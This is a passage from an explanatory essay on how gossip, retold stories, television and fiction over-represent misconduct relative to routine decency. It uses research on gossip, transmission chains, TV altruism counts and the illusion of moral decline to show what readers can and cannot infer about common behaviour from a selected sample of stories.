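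The Dutch participants probably reported less neutral talk because they had to remember it. A recorder picks up the remark that Sandra is at the dentist, but few people would think of it when a text message arrives an hour later. Even when someone mentions uneventful conduct, it can also be lost at recall.

Gossip at work can be much more negative. *Capturing Workplace Gossip as Dynamic Conversational Events* analyses meetings of eight care teams, whose members made 626 remarks about absent colleagues and others in the organisation. On average, 27.2 per cent of this gossip was negative, 7 per cent was positive, and the rest was neutral or ambiguous. One team made no negative remarks. Meetings are held partly to deal with problems, so a colleague who did her job as expected gives the others little to discuss.

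These results do not support the idea that people talk mainly about each other's misdeeds. But if decent acts are much more common than rude ones, equal amounts of praise and complaint would mean that a rude act is much more likely to be talked about than a decent one. In the home recordings from eight cultures, people met small requests about eight times as often as they refused them. Gossip also covers events such as new jobs and illnesses, so its positive share overstates how much good conduct it reports.

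Routine decency seems to be underrepresented mostly because people don't mention it, and only a little because they prefer scandal. Neutral gossip may even preserve a good deal of it. When a woman says that her brother is collecting their mother from the station at four, she is not praising him, but a listener can learn that sons collect their mothers from stations. Such talk seldom gets into print. Atari and colleagues published their data but had to withhold the recordings that might identify someone.

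### Choosing what to pass on

A recording shows what people said, but not which events they had in mind and left out. In *How ‘who someone is’ and ‘what they did’ influences gossiping about them*, Lee, Kralik and colleagues (2022) showed participants in South Korea 144 events, each described in a sentence or two, and asked whether they would spread the information. The person in each event was a close friend the participant had named earlier, a celebrity, or a stranger from an obscure place.

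Participants rated the events they chose to spread as rarer, more interesting and more emotional than the ones they kept to themselves. This was true of both good and bad events, as Labov's account of reportability would predict. Participants spread bad events slightly more than good ones, but the kind of event had a much larger effect than whether it was good or bad (partial eta squared, a measure of effect size from 0 to 1, was 0.162 for the former and 0.001 for the latter).

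Participants were less willing to spread everyday social events, such as baking cookies with a neighbour, than any of the five kinds of moral event. They were most willing to spread events involving care or harm, where the researchers had deliberately concentrated on heroic kindness, such as jumping onto a subway track to save somebody who had fallen. The researchers' list of events also includes two clear acts of routine decency, giving up a bus seat to an elderly person and washing one's hands before leaving the washroom. The first belongs to a category that also contains cursing at one's grandfather, so the category's average is a poor guide to how many people would pass on news of the bus seat.

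Participants were also readier to spread good news than bad about their friends, but readier to spread bad news than good about celebrities and strangers. Lee and colleagues think people hold back because gossiping about a friend's faults can have consequences. If people behave this way outside the laboratory, praise will circulate mostly in private, among those who know the person, while blame will attach to public figures whom newspapers write about, so readers who depend on print would see more blame than praise.

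### What survives retelling

Psychologists use transmission chains to study what happens to a story as it passes from person to person. The first participant reads a short text and writes it down from memory, the second reads that version and does the same, and so on. Researchers then check which details of the original remain.

In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues passed a story containing pleasant, unpleasant and ambiguous events down 92 chains of four people. Participants retained the unpleasant events better than the pleasant ones, and the ambiguous events became more negative with retelling. Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, also found a strong advantage for negative emotional content and none for positive. In the same experiment, gossip about third parties survived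 no better than basic social interaction, so people do not always forget ordinary dealings.

Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, used a stricter design. He recruited 1,080 British participants for chains of three, and made two versions of each story that differed in a single detail. In one story, the cause of a hospital disease outbreak was either contaminated faeces in the toilets or one person touching another. For each of three kinds of content, 60 chains received the version he expected to spread and 60 received a neutral one.

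In Acerbi's study, participants preserved more of a story when its changed detail was negative or concerned a threat. Both effects were small (coefficients of 0.126 and 0.098). Disgust, which had helped stories survive in earlier experiments, had no reliable effect (0.040). Acerbi ran everything twice, and the predicted advantage appeared in four of six comparisons when he analysed the rounds separately. None of his stories had a positive version, so his results show that bad details outlast neutral ones but not that they outlast good ones.

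The main contrary evidence comes from Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues (2019), in *Social transmission favours the ‘morally good’ over the ‘merely arousing’*. They used pairs of stories that differed in whether somebody had acted deliberately. In one pair, Nigel returns to his bike in the rain and finds a tyre flattened by either a thorn or a vandal. Overall, participants retained the deliberate versions no better than the accidental ones. They retained more of a story the more morally good other readers had rated it, while ratings of badness made no difference. For each extra point of goodness, the odds that a participant kept a given detail rose by a factor of about 2.2 in the first experiment and about 1.5 in the second.

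This advantage for goodness is uncertain. The first experiment had only 40 participants, who read ten stories, and the second had 36, who read eight. Most participants were young women. In the first experiment, stories that aroused anger or disgust survived better than stories that aroused gratitude or elevation, the uplift people feel on seeing someone else's goodness. The researchers estimated the effect of goodness after allowing for these emotions, but good deeds usually arouse gratitude and elevation. A story about a good deed may therefore survive better because of its goodness but less well because of the emotions it arouses. With so few stories, it is hard to tell which effect is larger.

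An unpleasant event, such as a cancelled flight, need not involve wrongdoing, so Bebbington's results do not show that people remember misconduct better than kindness. Other evidence suggests that wrongdoing can distort memory. Stubbersfield and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by David Pizarro and others, in which participants read about a man who left a restaurant without paying. They later remembered the bill as larger than it was if he had done it on purpose, but not if he had forgotten.

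Stubbersfield (2022) notes that researchers in this field have mostly studied what people preserve in recall-based chains. Participants have to retell the story whether or not they think it worth telling. The method therefore suits the Stanford finding that readers remember mishaps better than routine actions, but it misses the decision on which Labov's theory depends, which is whether to tell the story at all. For example, people would probably not choose to tell a story about a neighbour returning an umbrella on time.

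To study that decision, Acerbi showed the same stories to another 1,200 people and asked whether they would share them online. The negative version of a story nearly doubled the odds of sharing, both anonymously and with friends. Threats made no reliable difference, and participants were less willing to share the disgusting version anonymously than the neutral one. When he analysed the two rounds separately, participants clearly favoured the negative, threatening or disgusting version in only two of twelve comparisons. Participants agreed to share a story only 482 times out of 1,800 when sharing would be anonymous and 322 times out of 1,800 when it would be with friends, perhaps because events such as an outbreak in a distant hospital did not affect them.

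Long chains of retelling may also be uncommon in ordinary conversation. About three-quarters of the Dutch gossip came from first-hand experience, so most of it had not been passed on many times. Retelling matters more for rumours, legends and folktales, where the evidence is also mixed. Stubbersfield and colleagues cite one analysis that found that negative content was overrepresented in online urban legends, and another in which funny legends outnumbered those that aroused negative emotions.

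### Helping on television and in folktales

Television shows plenty of kindness, so the preference for the rare and the emotional does not carry over unchanged into fiction. *Altruism on American television* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2006) examined 2,227 programmes of different genres on 18 channels and found somebody helping or sharing in 73 per cent of them, at a rate of 2.92 acts an hour. Children's cable channels had the highest rate, at 4.02. The helpers were most often adult white men, and many of the acts appeared in a humorous, realistic or rewarding context.

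Older and more specialised counts are higher. In an analysis of American broadcasting in 1974, described by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (1996), Robert Liebert and Rita Poulos counted eleven altruistic acts and six sympathetic ones an hour. Characters resisted temptation or controlled an aggressive impulse less than once an hour. Laura Padilla-Walker and colleagues reported in 2013 that characters in Disney's animated films did something prosocial, meaning something that benefits others, about once a minute.

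Folktales can also encourage cooperation. The Agta, who hunt, fish and gather in the Philippines, tell a story in which the sun and the moon quarrel over who should light the sky. When the moon proves as strong as the sun, they agree that the sun will light the day and the moon the night. Andrea Migliano's research group, which published an account of Agta storytelling in 2017, interprets such stories as teaching cooperation and equality between the sexes, and found similar themes in the stories of other foraging peoples. The plot still begins with a quarrel, and the story leaves out the many days on which the sun and moon keep their agreement.

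### What counts as help

The television figures depend on a definition that excludes much of routine decency. *Application of the Altruistic Behavior Coding Scheme to Cross-Cultural Contexts* (Smith, Bresnahan and Smith, 2011) defines an altruistic act as one intended to benefit others "beyond simple sociability or duties associated with role", where roles include those of family and work. A doctor's operation on a child does not qualify, but reading to the unconscious child hours afterwards does. A father's hug as his daughter leaves for college qualifies if he has never shown affection before.

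On Ruth's Tuesday, the colleague who admitted forgetting the invoice and the supplier who rang at ten were doing their jobs. Passing the salt is sociability, and holding the lift may be too. Showing a new starter how to unjam the printer might count as altruism if nobody had asked Ruth to do it. The boy with the glove would certainly count. Coders watching a film of her whole day would therefore record perhaps two or three altruistic acts, and none of the honesty or punctuality.

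The definition of altruism also shifts with culture. Smith, Bresnahan and Smith describe a wealthy Filipino optician who gave jobs and lodging to many relatives from the provinces. Coders would class this as altruism in an individualistic culture, but in his own it was expected of a man in his position. Paying for these relatives to go to college went beyond what was expected, so it counted as altruism even there. The researchers therefore decide what to count by separating the exceptional from the expected, the same distinction that makes conduct worth telling in the theories of Labov and Bruner.

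This makes it hard to tell whether the help on television is routine or heroic. The coders recorded whether an act had a cost for the helper but not how large it was, so a small embarrassment and a death both count. The scheme also has stricter categories. The strictest requires a cost, a benefit, empathy, a primary concern for the other person and an easy way out of helping, and is meant to capture behaviour like that of hospice volunteers or people who hid Jews from the Nazis. The rate of 2.92 an hour covers all helping and sharing that passes the basic test. Much of this help must be fairly minor, since so much of it is humorous, but by definition it goes beyond what the helper's role requires.

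Motives also complicate counts of helping acts. In *The Representation of Altruistic and Egoistic Motivations in Children's TV Programming*, Tamborini, Hahn and colleagues examined characters' motives as well as their actions and found that children's programmes stressed egoistic motives, such as competence and autonomy. A character who helps a friend in order to prove herself would be included in a count of helping acts, but would teach viewers something different about why people help than an altruistic character would.

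### Screen kindness and kitchen kindness

It is tempting to set these rates beside the home recordings, in which people met each other's small needs about twenty times an hour.

| Setting | What researchers counted | Acts per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Home life in eight cultures, on video | Small needs that another person met at once | About 20 |
| American television, 1974 | Altruistic and sympathetic acts | 17 |
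| American television, 2006 study | Helping and sharing beyond sociability and role | 2.92 |
| Children's cable channels, 2006 study | The same | 4.02 |
| Disney's animated films | Prosocial acts | About 60 |

It doesn't mean much that, on these numbers, families are nearly seven times as helpful as television and a third as helpful as Disney. Most of the help in the home recordings went to relatives, friends and neighbours who wanted something like a knife. The television scheme tends to exclude such help as sociability or family duty. The fall from 17 to 2.92 between the two television counts may also reflect different definitions, so it is not good evidence that American programmes became less kind.

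An hour of film also differs from an hour of home recording. The home recordings show continuous life among people who are together and often busy with the same task. A film may fit a year into ninety minutes and leave out the hours when nobody speaks. Because it consists mostly of scenes between characters, it offers more chances to help per minute than life does. A Disney heroine who helps somebody every minute of the film may be no kinder over that year than a moderately considerate neighbour.

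Counts per hour also don't account for how often help was needed. The home recordings included refusals and ignored requests as well as help, but the television studies counted only help, so their figures cannot show what share of characters who need something get it. For routine decency, that share would be more informative than the hourly rate. A comparison would have to include small background requests in scenes about something else, such as a detective asking for coffee while she questions a suspect. Scriptwriters might well leave out such a request if it is granted, but they have some reason to include a refusal, since it could lead to an argument.

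## What can be inferred about common behaviour from a selected sample of events

Counting helpful acts on television is a poor way to find out how often people help, because scriptwriters decide which acts to show. But if their choices follow a pattern, a reader might be able to correct for it.

### The odds formula

Multiply the number of decent acts in life by their telling probability, and the result is the number that become stories. The same goes for indecent acts. Dividing the decent total by the indecent one gives:

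odds in stories = odds in life × (telling probability of decent acts ÷ telling probability of indecent acts)

The odds are the number of decent acts for every indecent one. If people were equally likely to recount either kind of act, the odds in their stories would match the true odds.

In home recordings from eight cultures, people met 752 requests and refused 90, or about 8.4 to 1, leaving aside the 108 requests they ignored. Nobody knows how often people mention such moments afterwards, but suppose they mention one act of help in 1,000 and one refusal in 50. An act of help is then 1/20 as likely to be mentioned as a refusal, so the odds in the stories fall to about 0.42 to 1. Refusals make up about 11 per cent of the events but about 71 per cent of the stories, even if every story is accurate.

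The economist Kristoffer Nimark derived the same relation for news in *Man-Bites-Dog Business Cycles* (2013). He starts from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, and considers reports that are more likely to appear when an event is unusual. One example is a Bloomberg Television segment on the few stocks whose prices moved most that day. A viewer who took these stocks as typical would think the market much more volatile than it is.

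Nimark also shows that when no report appears, belief should shift towards the common event, though the shift can be tiny. With the figures above, if someone made a request at dinner and nobody mentioned it afterwards, the chance that somebody met it rises from 89.3 to 89.5 per cent. Ruth's husband can infer something from what she leaves out, because he knows that she had a whole day and described most of it as "fine". A reader in a library can't do the same, because nobody lists the dinners that no novelist wrote about.

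### Working backwards

To estimate how common help is relative to refusal, a reader has to divide the odds of help in the stories by the ratio of the probability that help is told to the probability that refusal is told. With 75 stories of help, 180 of refusal and a ratio of 1 to 20, the true odds are about 8.3 to 1 in favour of help. Without that ratio, the same stories are consistent with very different societies.

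| How much likelier a refusal is to become a story | Share of requests that people meet in life |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 29 per cent |
| 5 times | 68 per cent |
| 20 times | 89 per cent |
| 100 times | 98 per cent |

A million stories of the same kind would confirm more precisely that 71 per cent of them concern refusals, but would not show which row of the table is right. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the available kind would settle its value, and the rate at which people meet requests is not identifiable from stories alone.

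Ecologists have the same problem with chance sightings of plants and animals. Fithian, Elith and colleagues (2014), in *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models*, studied records of 36 species of eucalyptus in south-eastern Australia, which cluster near Sydney and the coast because people are concentrated there. They estimate that observers had recorded about three trees in 1,000 near Sydney and about three in ten million in the most rugged inland areas. If there were twice as many trees and observers were half as likely to record each one, the records would look the same, however many the researchers collected. One common method's estimate of the total population always equals the number of records. A reader who took the number of good deeds in novels for the number in life would be making the same mistake.

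The missing information has to come from somewhere else. *Nondetection sampling bias in marked presence-only data* (2013), which presents methods for analysing sightings of whooping cranes, states that the sightings contain no information about the chance of detecting a crane.

Sightings can still support comparisons. According to *Finite-sample equivalence in statistical models for presence-only data* (2012), they yield at best a relative rate of occurrence. If observers have the same habits in two valleys, and one valley produces three times as many records of a tree species, it probably has three times as many of those trees. Likewise, if people in two towns have the same taste in stories, a reader could tell from the stories which town's finders return lost wallets more often, but not how often they do so in either town.

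However, the comparison fails if whatever makes an act common also affects whether people tell of it. Fithian and colleagues give the example of rugged terrain, which keeps observers away and also affects how many trees grow there. More sightings cannot separate the two effects. Rarity is a similar factor in storytelling. Suppose finders return 900 of every 1,000 lost wallets in one town and 600 in another, and keep the rest. Suppose also that an act's chance of becoming a story is inversely proportional to how common it is. If people in the first town tell of one return in 90 and one theft in 10, people in the second tell of one return in 60 and one theft in 40. Both towns then produce ten stories of returned wallets and ten of stolen ones. Real tellers don't follow this rule strictly, since stakes and audience matter too, but the closer they come to it, the less we can infer from their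 stories about what is usual.

Fithian and colleagues recommend adding a little unbiased data, which they say "can go a long way". They combined the chance records with systematic surveys at more than 32,000 sites, and assumed that the bias varies from place to place in the same way for every species, because it depends mainly on where observers go. Comparing an evening of home video with the anecdotes the family later told about it would similarly give a rough telling ratio for small requests. Applying that ratio to promises or lost wallets would be risky, because storytellers choose events largely by kind, so the bias may differ from one kind to another.

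The direction of the ratio is useful even when its size is unknown. If a reader knows only that people would rather tell stories about refusals than about help, the 29 per cent in the top row becomes a minimum. Stories contain some evidence of the direction, because their characters also tell stories and get bored. In Sagar's novel, Nanette objects to reading about a dull dinner party, so a reader can infer that dull dinner parties take place and that people seldom write about them, but not how many there are.

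### Mistaking kindness for heroism

If the example also includes 100 rare and costly kindnesses, such as giving a kidney to a colleague, and people tell of half of them, the stories contain 75 acts of routine help, 180 refusals and 50 costly kindnesses. Kind acts rise from 29 to 41 per cent of the stories, which is closer to their true share. But costly kindnesses make up 40 per cent of the kind acts in the stories, compared with about one in 750 in life.

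A reader can make two separate mistakes, one about how often people are kind and one about what kindness usually involves. A library with enough rescues could show the right proportion of good acts to bad ones and still contain almost no small kindnesses, such as passing the salt. Someone who had read only that library might think that kindness usually requires a large sacrifice, and that a person who has never made one is not kind.

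Selected events become a worse guide to common behaviour as the number of events grows. Chahrour, Nimark and Pitschner point out in *Sectoral Media Focus* that the more events the news media can choose from, the more extreme the event they report is likely to be. A family choosing the kindest thing that happened at home this week may pick a lift to the station, while a newspaper choosing from a whole country will find someone who went into a river to save a child.

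People are also selective about which wrongdoing they recount. Most of the filmed refusals came with a reason and caused the other person little trouble, while the Norwegian sailor used a knife. Stories therefore make bad behaviour seem more serious than it usually is, as well as more common.

### Clues inside the stories

The formula counts each story as one event. But a story also contains many details the teller included for other reasons, and a careful reader can look for signs of what is usual in those details.

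Labov thought that a teller traces causes back until he reaches something people usually do, so a reader could look for common behaviour in whatever characters do without a stated reason. Shambaugh does not explain why sailors drink together in port, and Ellen Laidlaw does not explain why a wife would make her sick husband coffee. These omissions are fair evidence of what tellers think their listeners will accept without question, though this may hold only in their own circle. The openings are themselves a skewed sample, because each has to lead to something worth telling. Shambaugh's story could not have opened with the sailors staying aboard to write letters, because that would not have led to a cut throat. Labov also concedes that he has no direct evidence that narrators build their stories backwards in this way.

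Surprise and blame both point to a norm, but surprise shows what people expect to happen and blame shows what they think should happen. If a woman cannot believe that her brother forgot their mother's birthday, he probably remembers it most years. If she says "typical", she still thinks he should have remembered, but he probably often forgets. Words such as "again" and "for once" also suggest how often something happens.

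Readers are most likely to misjudge how common a behaviour is when a narrator blames someone for it without expressing surprise, because people may widely profess a norm they seldom keep. In the wallet experiment, staff wrote to fewer than half the owners of wallets without money, though most staff would presumably have agreed that a lost wallet should be returned. A reader of a novel full of indignation about unreturned wallets would correctly learn the norm, but not how often people follow it. The indignation may also be one-sided. Labov says that praise and blame reflect the narrator's viewpoint, usually without the narrator intending it. His impression is that Shambaugh's story grips listeners who find Shambaugh insensitive as much as those who take his side.

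Labov also argues that narrators evaluate what happened by comparing it with what did not, so negative sentences are worth collecting. The boy with cramp mentions that the scoutmaster paid no attention because a scoutmaster should have. Narrators have no reason to mention the absence of something nobody expected. Likewise, "He didn't even apologise" shows that people expect apologies. But a negative can also express relief. A child who reports that her father didn't shout may come from a home where he usually does, and Silja listed the people who stayed out of her father's hospital room because she had dreaded them.

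Excuses are among the better clues to common behaviour. *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (Rossi et al.) reports that people usually give a reason for refusing to help and hardly ever give one for helping. Even a story in which nobody helps can therefore show, through the characters' excuses, that they were supposed to help.

But tellers also select among refusals. The researchers found that unexplained refusals, such as "Get your own knife!", tend to cause friction, which probably makes them better material for stories. Suppose that people mention one in 200 refusals that came with a reason and one in 16 that did not, which averages about one in 50. Although 74 per cent of refusals in life come with a reason, only about 19 per cent of those in stories would. People may also keep making excuses for not doing something after most have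 stopped doing it. Many people who walk past a charity collector mutter that they have no change, but it would be wrong to infer from this that most people give.

Minor characters who simply do their jobs may be fiction's closest thing to an unselected sample, because writers include them for reasons other than their conduct. The conductress in Laidlaw's story is there because the old man's wife took the bus. Tellers also often put routine actions in subordinate clauses, so someone who collected phrases like "after he had paid" would have many routine acts that nobody included for their interest.

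Even minor characters are a selected sample, since a novelist is more likely to keep a waiter who spills the soup than one who doesn't. Plots also need some occupations and kinds of behaviour more than others. A detective novel, for example, needs several witnesses who lie, so a reader who took them as typical would overestimate how often people lie. Minor characters mostly appear doing their jobs, so they provide less evidence of how people treat their neighbours.

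All these clues assume that the story takes place in a world like the real one. In "Little Red Riding Hood" nobody explains how a wolf can talk, and the girl isn't surprised when he does, so the rule that unexplained conduct is usual would imply that talking wolves are common. Similarly, villagers in a long detective series may take a tenth murder calmly, though real villagers would not. Bruner observes that readers judge a narrative by whether it seems true to life and that realism in fiction is a literary convention. A convincing novel therefore need not show accurately how common anything is.

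People usually know whether they are reading fact or fiction, but not always. Bruner tells how Mary McCarthy arranged some of her short stories by the age of the heroine, added linking passages and published them as an autobiography, *Memories of a Catholic Girlhood*. Readers then took her new stories for further instalments of her life. Those readers could at least use their own experience to recognise some stories as fiction, such as those in which wolves talk. A reader who had only the stories would have to work out from them alone which to believe.

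### Naive readers and readers who model the teller

A naive reader assumes that the mix of events in stories matches the mix in life. From the 75 stories of help and 180 of refusal, this reader concludes that people meet 29 per cent of requests. A reader who models the storyteller also considers how likely each event was to become a story. If this reader thinks a refusal is between five and 100 times as likely to be worth telling as an act of help, the estimate is between 68 and 98 per cent. This range includes the true figure of 89 per cent only because the reader's guess about storytellers was sound, and the 255 stories could not have confirmed that guess.

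A reader who models how tellers select events can learn from the stories alone what people in a community think they owe each other, which failures need an excuse, and what conduct a teller can leave unexplained. The reader can also rank towns or periods by how often people help, assuming tellers in all of them select events the same way. To estimate how often people keep the norms, or how much of their kindness is routine, the reader needs outside evidence about how people behave or how tellers select events.

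Human listeners do take the teller into account, though weakly. In *This Better Be Interesting*, Rohde, Hoek and colleagues (2022) asked people to guess, for example, whether Liam has 21 T-shirts, close to what most people estimate, or 29. When told that his neighbour Rebecca "thinks" he has a certain number, participants leaned towards the typical figure. When she "announced" it, they chose the higher one about half the time. They also expected a less typical number when Rebecca spoke unprompted than when someone had asked her. The effects were small. Participants chose the higher number between 42 and 55 per cent of the time across the experiments, and the researchers could not rule out that they were relying on which words usually occur together.

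Other listeners' judgements look more naive. In *Hey, guess what* (Chi, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 575 Americans read short exchanges about somebody's friend. In one, a speaker reports that Anahita thanked her boss, and in some versions adds "She meant it" or "And hey, guess what, she meant it!" Participants rated how likely Anahita is to mean it when she thanks her boss. Across several hundred events, a plain mention of a typical act made people think it more typical of the person than if the speaker had not mentioned it. An emphatic mention made them think it less typical, especially when this reflected badly on the person, for example by implying that Anahita's thanks are usually insincere.

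By contrast, Kravtchenko and Demberg's readers thought slightly worse of John even after a plain mention that he had paid. Chi and colleagues suggest that the long introductions to those earlier stories, which spelled out what was typical, may have prompted readers to look for a hidden meaning. If they are right, mentioning routine decency in passing does not make it seem less common, and may make it seem a little more common.

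After a single mention of something unusual, such as Anahita being in tears, participants thought it more usual for her, whether or not the speaker emphasised it. That is reasonable for one person they knew nothing else about. But someone who raised their estimate of how common crime is after every crime report, without allowing for how the reports were chosen, would overestimate it.

Individuals also differ in how they handle such remarks. *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?* extended Kravtchenko and Demberg's experiment to study these differences. *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task* reports that Ryzhova and colleagues asked participants to justify their ratings and found that some had first inferred that John does not usually pay, then rejected the inference because not paying would be stealing. Their ratings looked the same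 as those of people who had never drawn it. *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (2026) uses a computer model of human thinking to explain these differences. In the model, people try several interpretations of a remark and weigh the effort each takes against its chance of success.

The participants who acquitted John relied partly on knowing how shoppers usually behave, and a reader who has only stories could not take that knowledge for granted. Rohde and colleagues describe a listener's expectation as the probability of an event multiplied by the probability that someone would mention it. A reader modelling behaviour from stories sees only the product, and has to learn one of the probabilities elsewhere to work out the other.

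A reader who knows that storytellers favour unusual events may also overcorrect and assume that any event people tell must be rare. But people also tell common events when they are important. Families tell of births, weddings and funerals, which happen to nearly everyone. A reader who assumed that every story describes something rare would take a story about a doctor who told a patient the truth about a tumour as a sign that doctors usually lie, when it may have been told only because the news was so bad.

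## What readers and viewers believe about other people

Most people think too poorly of strangers, even though they can check the impression they get from stories against a lifetime of dealing with neighbours, cashiers and colleagues. It is much less clear whether stories are to blame.

### Lost wallets and small favours

*Caring and sharing*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2025), compares how many lost wallets people expect to be returned with how many are returned when researchers drop them. People in Toronto expected 23 per cent to come back, and over 80 per cent did. Strangers in twenty North American cities returned two-thirds of 200 wallets, double the rate that Americans expected in a 2019 survey. In the 40-country experiment, which tested staff at counters rather than people who found wallets in the street, the return rate was 1.8 times the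 expected rate.

Expectations were still roughly in the right order, as they would be if people's bias were about the same size in every country. In countries where staff returned more wallets, people also expected strangers to return more (a correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match). Smaller tests by the magazine Reader's Digest gave a correlation of 0.71 in 1996 but only 0.19 in 2018, with one city representing each country.

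In *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, Zhao and Epley (2022) found that people who needed help consistently underestimated how willing others were to give it. Their studies used imagined scenarios, recalled experiences and live encounters with 2,118 American adults. Zhao and Epley suggest that people hesitate to ask because they don't realise how positively helpers feel about helping.

### The illusion of moral decline

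People also tend to think that others are getting morally worse. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 survey questions about moral change that 220,772 Americans had answered between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of the questions, most respondents said that morality had declined. Surveys in 59 other countries gave a similar figure. In one of their own studies, 347 Americans rated how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in different years, on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.28 for 2020, 4.89 for the year the respondent turned twenty and 5.20 for the year the respondent was born.

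Nobody recorded how often people gave up their seats in 1965, so Mastroianni and Gilbert looked at what survey respondents had said about their own time. They found 107 questions that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart, such as whether the respondent had let a stranger go ahead in a queue during the past year. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in the answers. If everyday conduct had worsened as much as people believe, the answers should have worsened too.

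This is good evidence against a steep decline, but it doesn't show how well people actually behave. If respondents had always underestimated each other by the same margin, their answers would have been just as steady. Some habits may also have declined slightly. Helliwell and colleagues cite research in 24 American cities, where people helped strangers, for example by picking up dropped papers, 53 per cent of the time in 1994 and 49 per cent in 2005.

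Mastroianni and Gilbert think two biases may combine to create the illusion of moral decline. People pay more attention to bad information about others, and the mass media report a lot of it, so the present looks bad. Unpleasant memories also fade or lose their emotional force faster than pleasant ones, so the past looks good. The experiments in which unpleasant details survived retelling better do not necessarily contradict this memory bias, because they tested memory for a text that participants had just read, not for their own lives years later.

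If this explanation is right, the illusion should weaken when people judge those they know well, since most of what they hear about those people is good. It should also weaken for the years before they were born, which they can't remember. Both predictions held. Respondents thought that people in general had become less kind and honest between 2005 and 2020, but that the individuals in their own lives had improved. They saw no decline over the forty years before their birth.

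Mastroianni and Gilbert say only that these results make their explanation viable. People have other reasons to think well of their friends, and the past can look better even without bad news in the present. *Who Denigrates Today's Youth?* argues that adults project their present selves onto the children they grew up with, so a well-read adult remembers those children as readers. Adults with a bad trait, such as narcissism, were less inclined than others to think the young were declining.

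### Television and the mean world

The most sustained attempt to connect such beliefs with stories began with George Gerbner, a communication researcher who proposed in 1969 that mass-produced stories gradually shape how a whole society sees the world, a process he called cultivation. Because television shows a lot of violence, people who watch a lot of it should come to see the world as mean and agree that "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". Bilandzic, Schnell and Sukalla (2019), in *The cultivation of idealistic moral expectations*, describe this belief as a general expectation that others will regularly violate norms such as fairness, cooperation and care. Someone who held this belief strongly would expect little routine decency.

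Researchers usually test the theory by asking people how much television they watch and what they believe. The two are linked, but weakly. Morgan and Shanahan pooled twenty years of this research and found an average correlation of .09. A later pooling of 406 samples, from the 1970s onwards, gave .107. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023), in *Cultivation and social media*, found .123 for social media use. These averages cover many beliefs besides mistrust. If half of all people were mistrustful and half watched a lot of television, a correlation of .1 would mean that 55 per cent of heavy viewers were mistrustful, compared with 45 per cent of light viewers.

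Mustafaj and Van den Bulck (2021), in *Revisiting Cultivation as a Gravitational Process*, used a survey of more than 51,000 people in 27 European countries. Those who watched more television trusted others slightly less and were slightly more afraid to walk alone after dark. On a scale from 0 to 10, people who watched over three hours a day scored about a fifth of a point lower on trust than people who watched none. Differences between countries accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in trust. In the average country, viewing had no reliable link with worry about burglary or violent crime. Earlier researchers had failed to find Gerbner's mean-world pattern in Britain and Iceland.

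In the European survey, the link between viewing and fear was strongest in the Nordic countries and in others with generous welfare states, such as Germany and the Netherlands, where people were less afraid to begin with. Mustafaj and Van den Bulck suggest that people who already feel unsafe learn little more from television. Experience still seems to largely determine how afraid people are, and television then raises that fear a little.

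A one-time survey cannot show that television causes mistrust. People who distrust strangers may stay in and watch more of it, and poor health could both keep people indoors and make them anxious. Mustafaj and Van den Bulck controlled for age, sex and education, but not for every factor that might explain the link. A survey may also understate the effect, since Gerbner expected light viewers to absorb television's outlook from the heavy viewers they talk to. That may be so, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because it can explain a small gap between light and heavy viewers as easily as a large one.

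### News and fiction

Total viewing time includes the evening news, which seems more likely than a sitcom to make people wary. OnFiction (2008), a site about the psychology of fiction, describes a study in which Markus Appel asked 515 viewers how much they watched of 19 genres, four of them fictional. Heavy viewers overall were more likely to see the world as frightening, but viewers who watched a lot of fiction were more likely to believe that the world is just, meaning that people get what they deserve. Among the German participants, Appel also linked belief in a mean world to tabloid-style news.

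Bilandzic and colleagues looked for the same effect of fiction in 520 German adults, using Appel's questions. They found no link between watching crime drama, in which the police usually catch the culprit, and belief in a just world. They also found no link between watching medical dramas and greater faith in doctors, or between watching sitcoms and the belief that society tolerates odd people. People with more total viewing time held all three beliefs slightly more strongly, contrary to what one would expect from Gerbner. People who are easily absorbed in films and series also held these beliefs more strongly, but the survey cannot show whether absorption caused them.

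Believing in a just world is also different from believing that most people behave well. Someone who has watched hundreds of detective series could conclude both that murder is common and that murderers get caught. A happy ending therefore does little to correct the impression that murder is common, and viewers learn nothing from it about the neighbours who never became suspects.

### What reading fiction changes

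Experiments are better than surveys at identifying causes, because researchers decide at random who reads what. *Cognitive effects and correlates of reading fiction* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2024) combined 70 experiments that compared reading fiction with reading non-fiction, watching fiction or reading nothing. Reading fiction had a small cognitive benefit (0.14 of a standard deviation), enough for the average fiction reader to outscore about 56 per cent of the comparison group. The benefit was reliable only for empathy and mentalizing (working out what others think and feel), and it was smaller when the comparison group read non-fiction.

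Even this modest benefit is disputed. Several attempts to repeat the best-known results failed, and Wimmer, Currie and Friend (2021), in *Testing correlates of lifetime exposure to print fiction following a multi-method approach*, found no sign that students who had read more fiction were better at social or moral thinking. Across 114 studies, Wimmer and colleagues later found a correlation of .16 between lifetime reading of fiction and various mental abilities, strongest for verbal ability. The researchers leave the cause open, and clever or well-educated people may simply read more. Most experiments use a single short reading. Even if a story makes someone attend to other people's feelings for half an hour, it may have no lasting effect, and it cannot show what a childhood of reading does.

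None of this research quite measures what readers believe about people in general. Wimmer and colleagues sorted the outcomes of the experiments into empathy, mentalizing, knowledge, moral thinking, judgements of other social groups, and other outcomes, with no separate category for trust in people generally. A reader could become very good at telling when a character is lying without learning how often people lie. Stories in which people treat each other abominably could even increase empathy, since they give readers the most suffering to empathize with.

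Fiction can change beliefs about the real world. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, gave 81 people either a story that contained true and false claims about real-world topics or a control story. Readers of the false claims came to believe them, and the effect was larger in a group tested two weeks later. One possible reason, which Wimmer and colleagues discuss, is that readers remember information but forget that it came from a novel.

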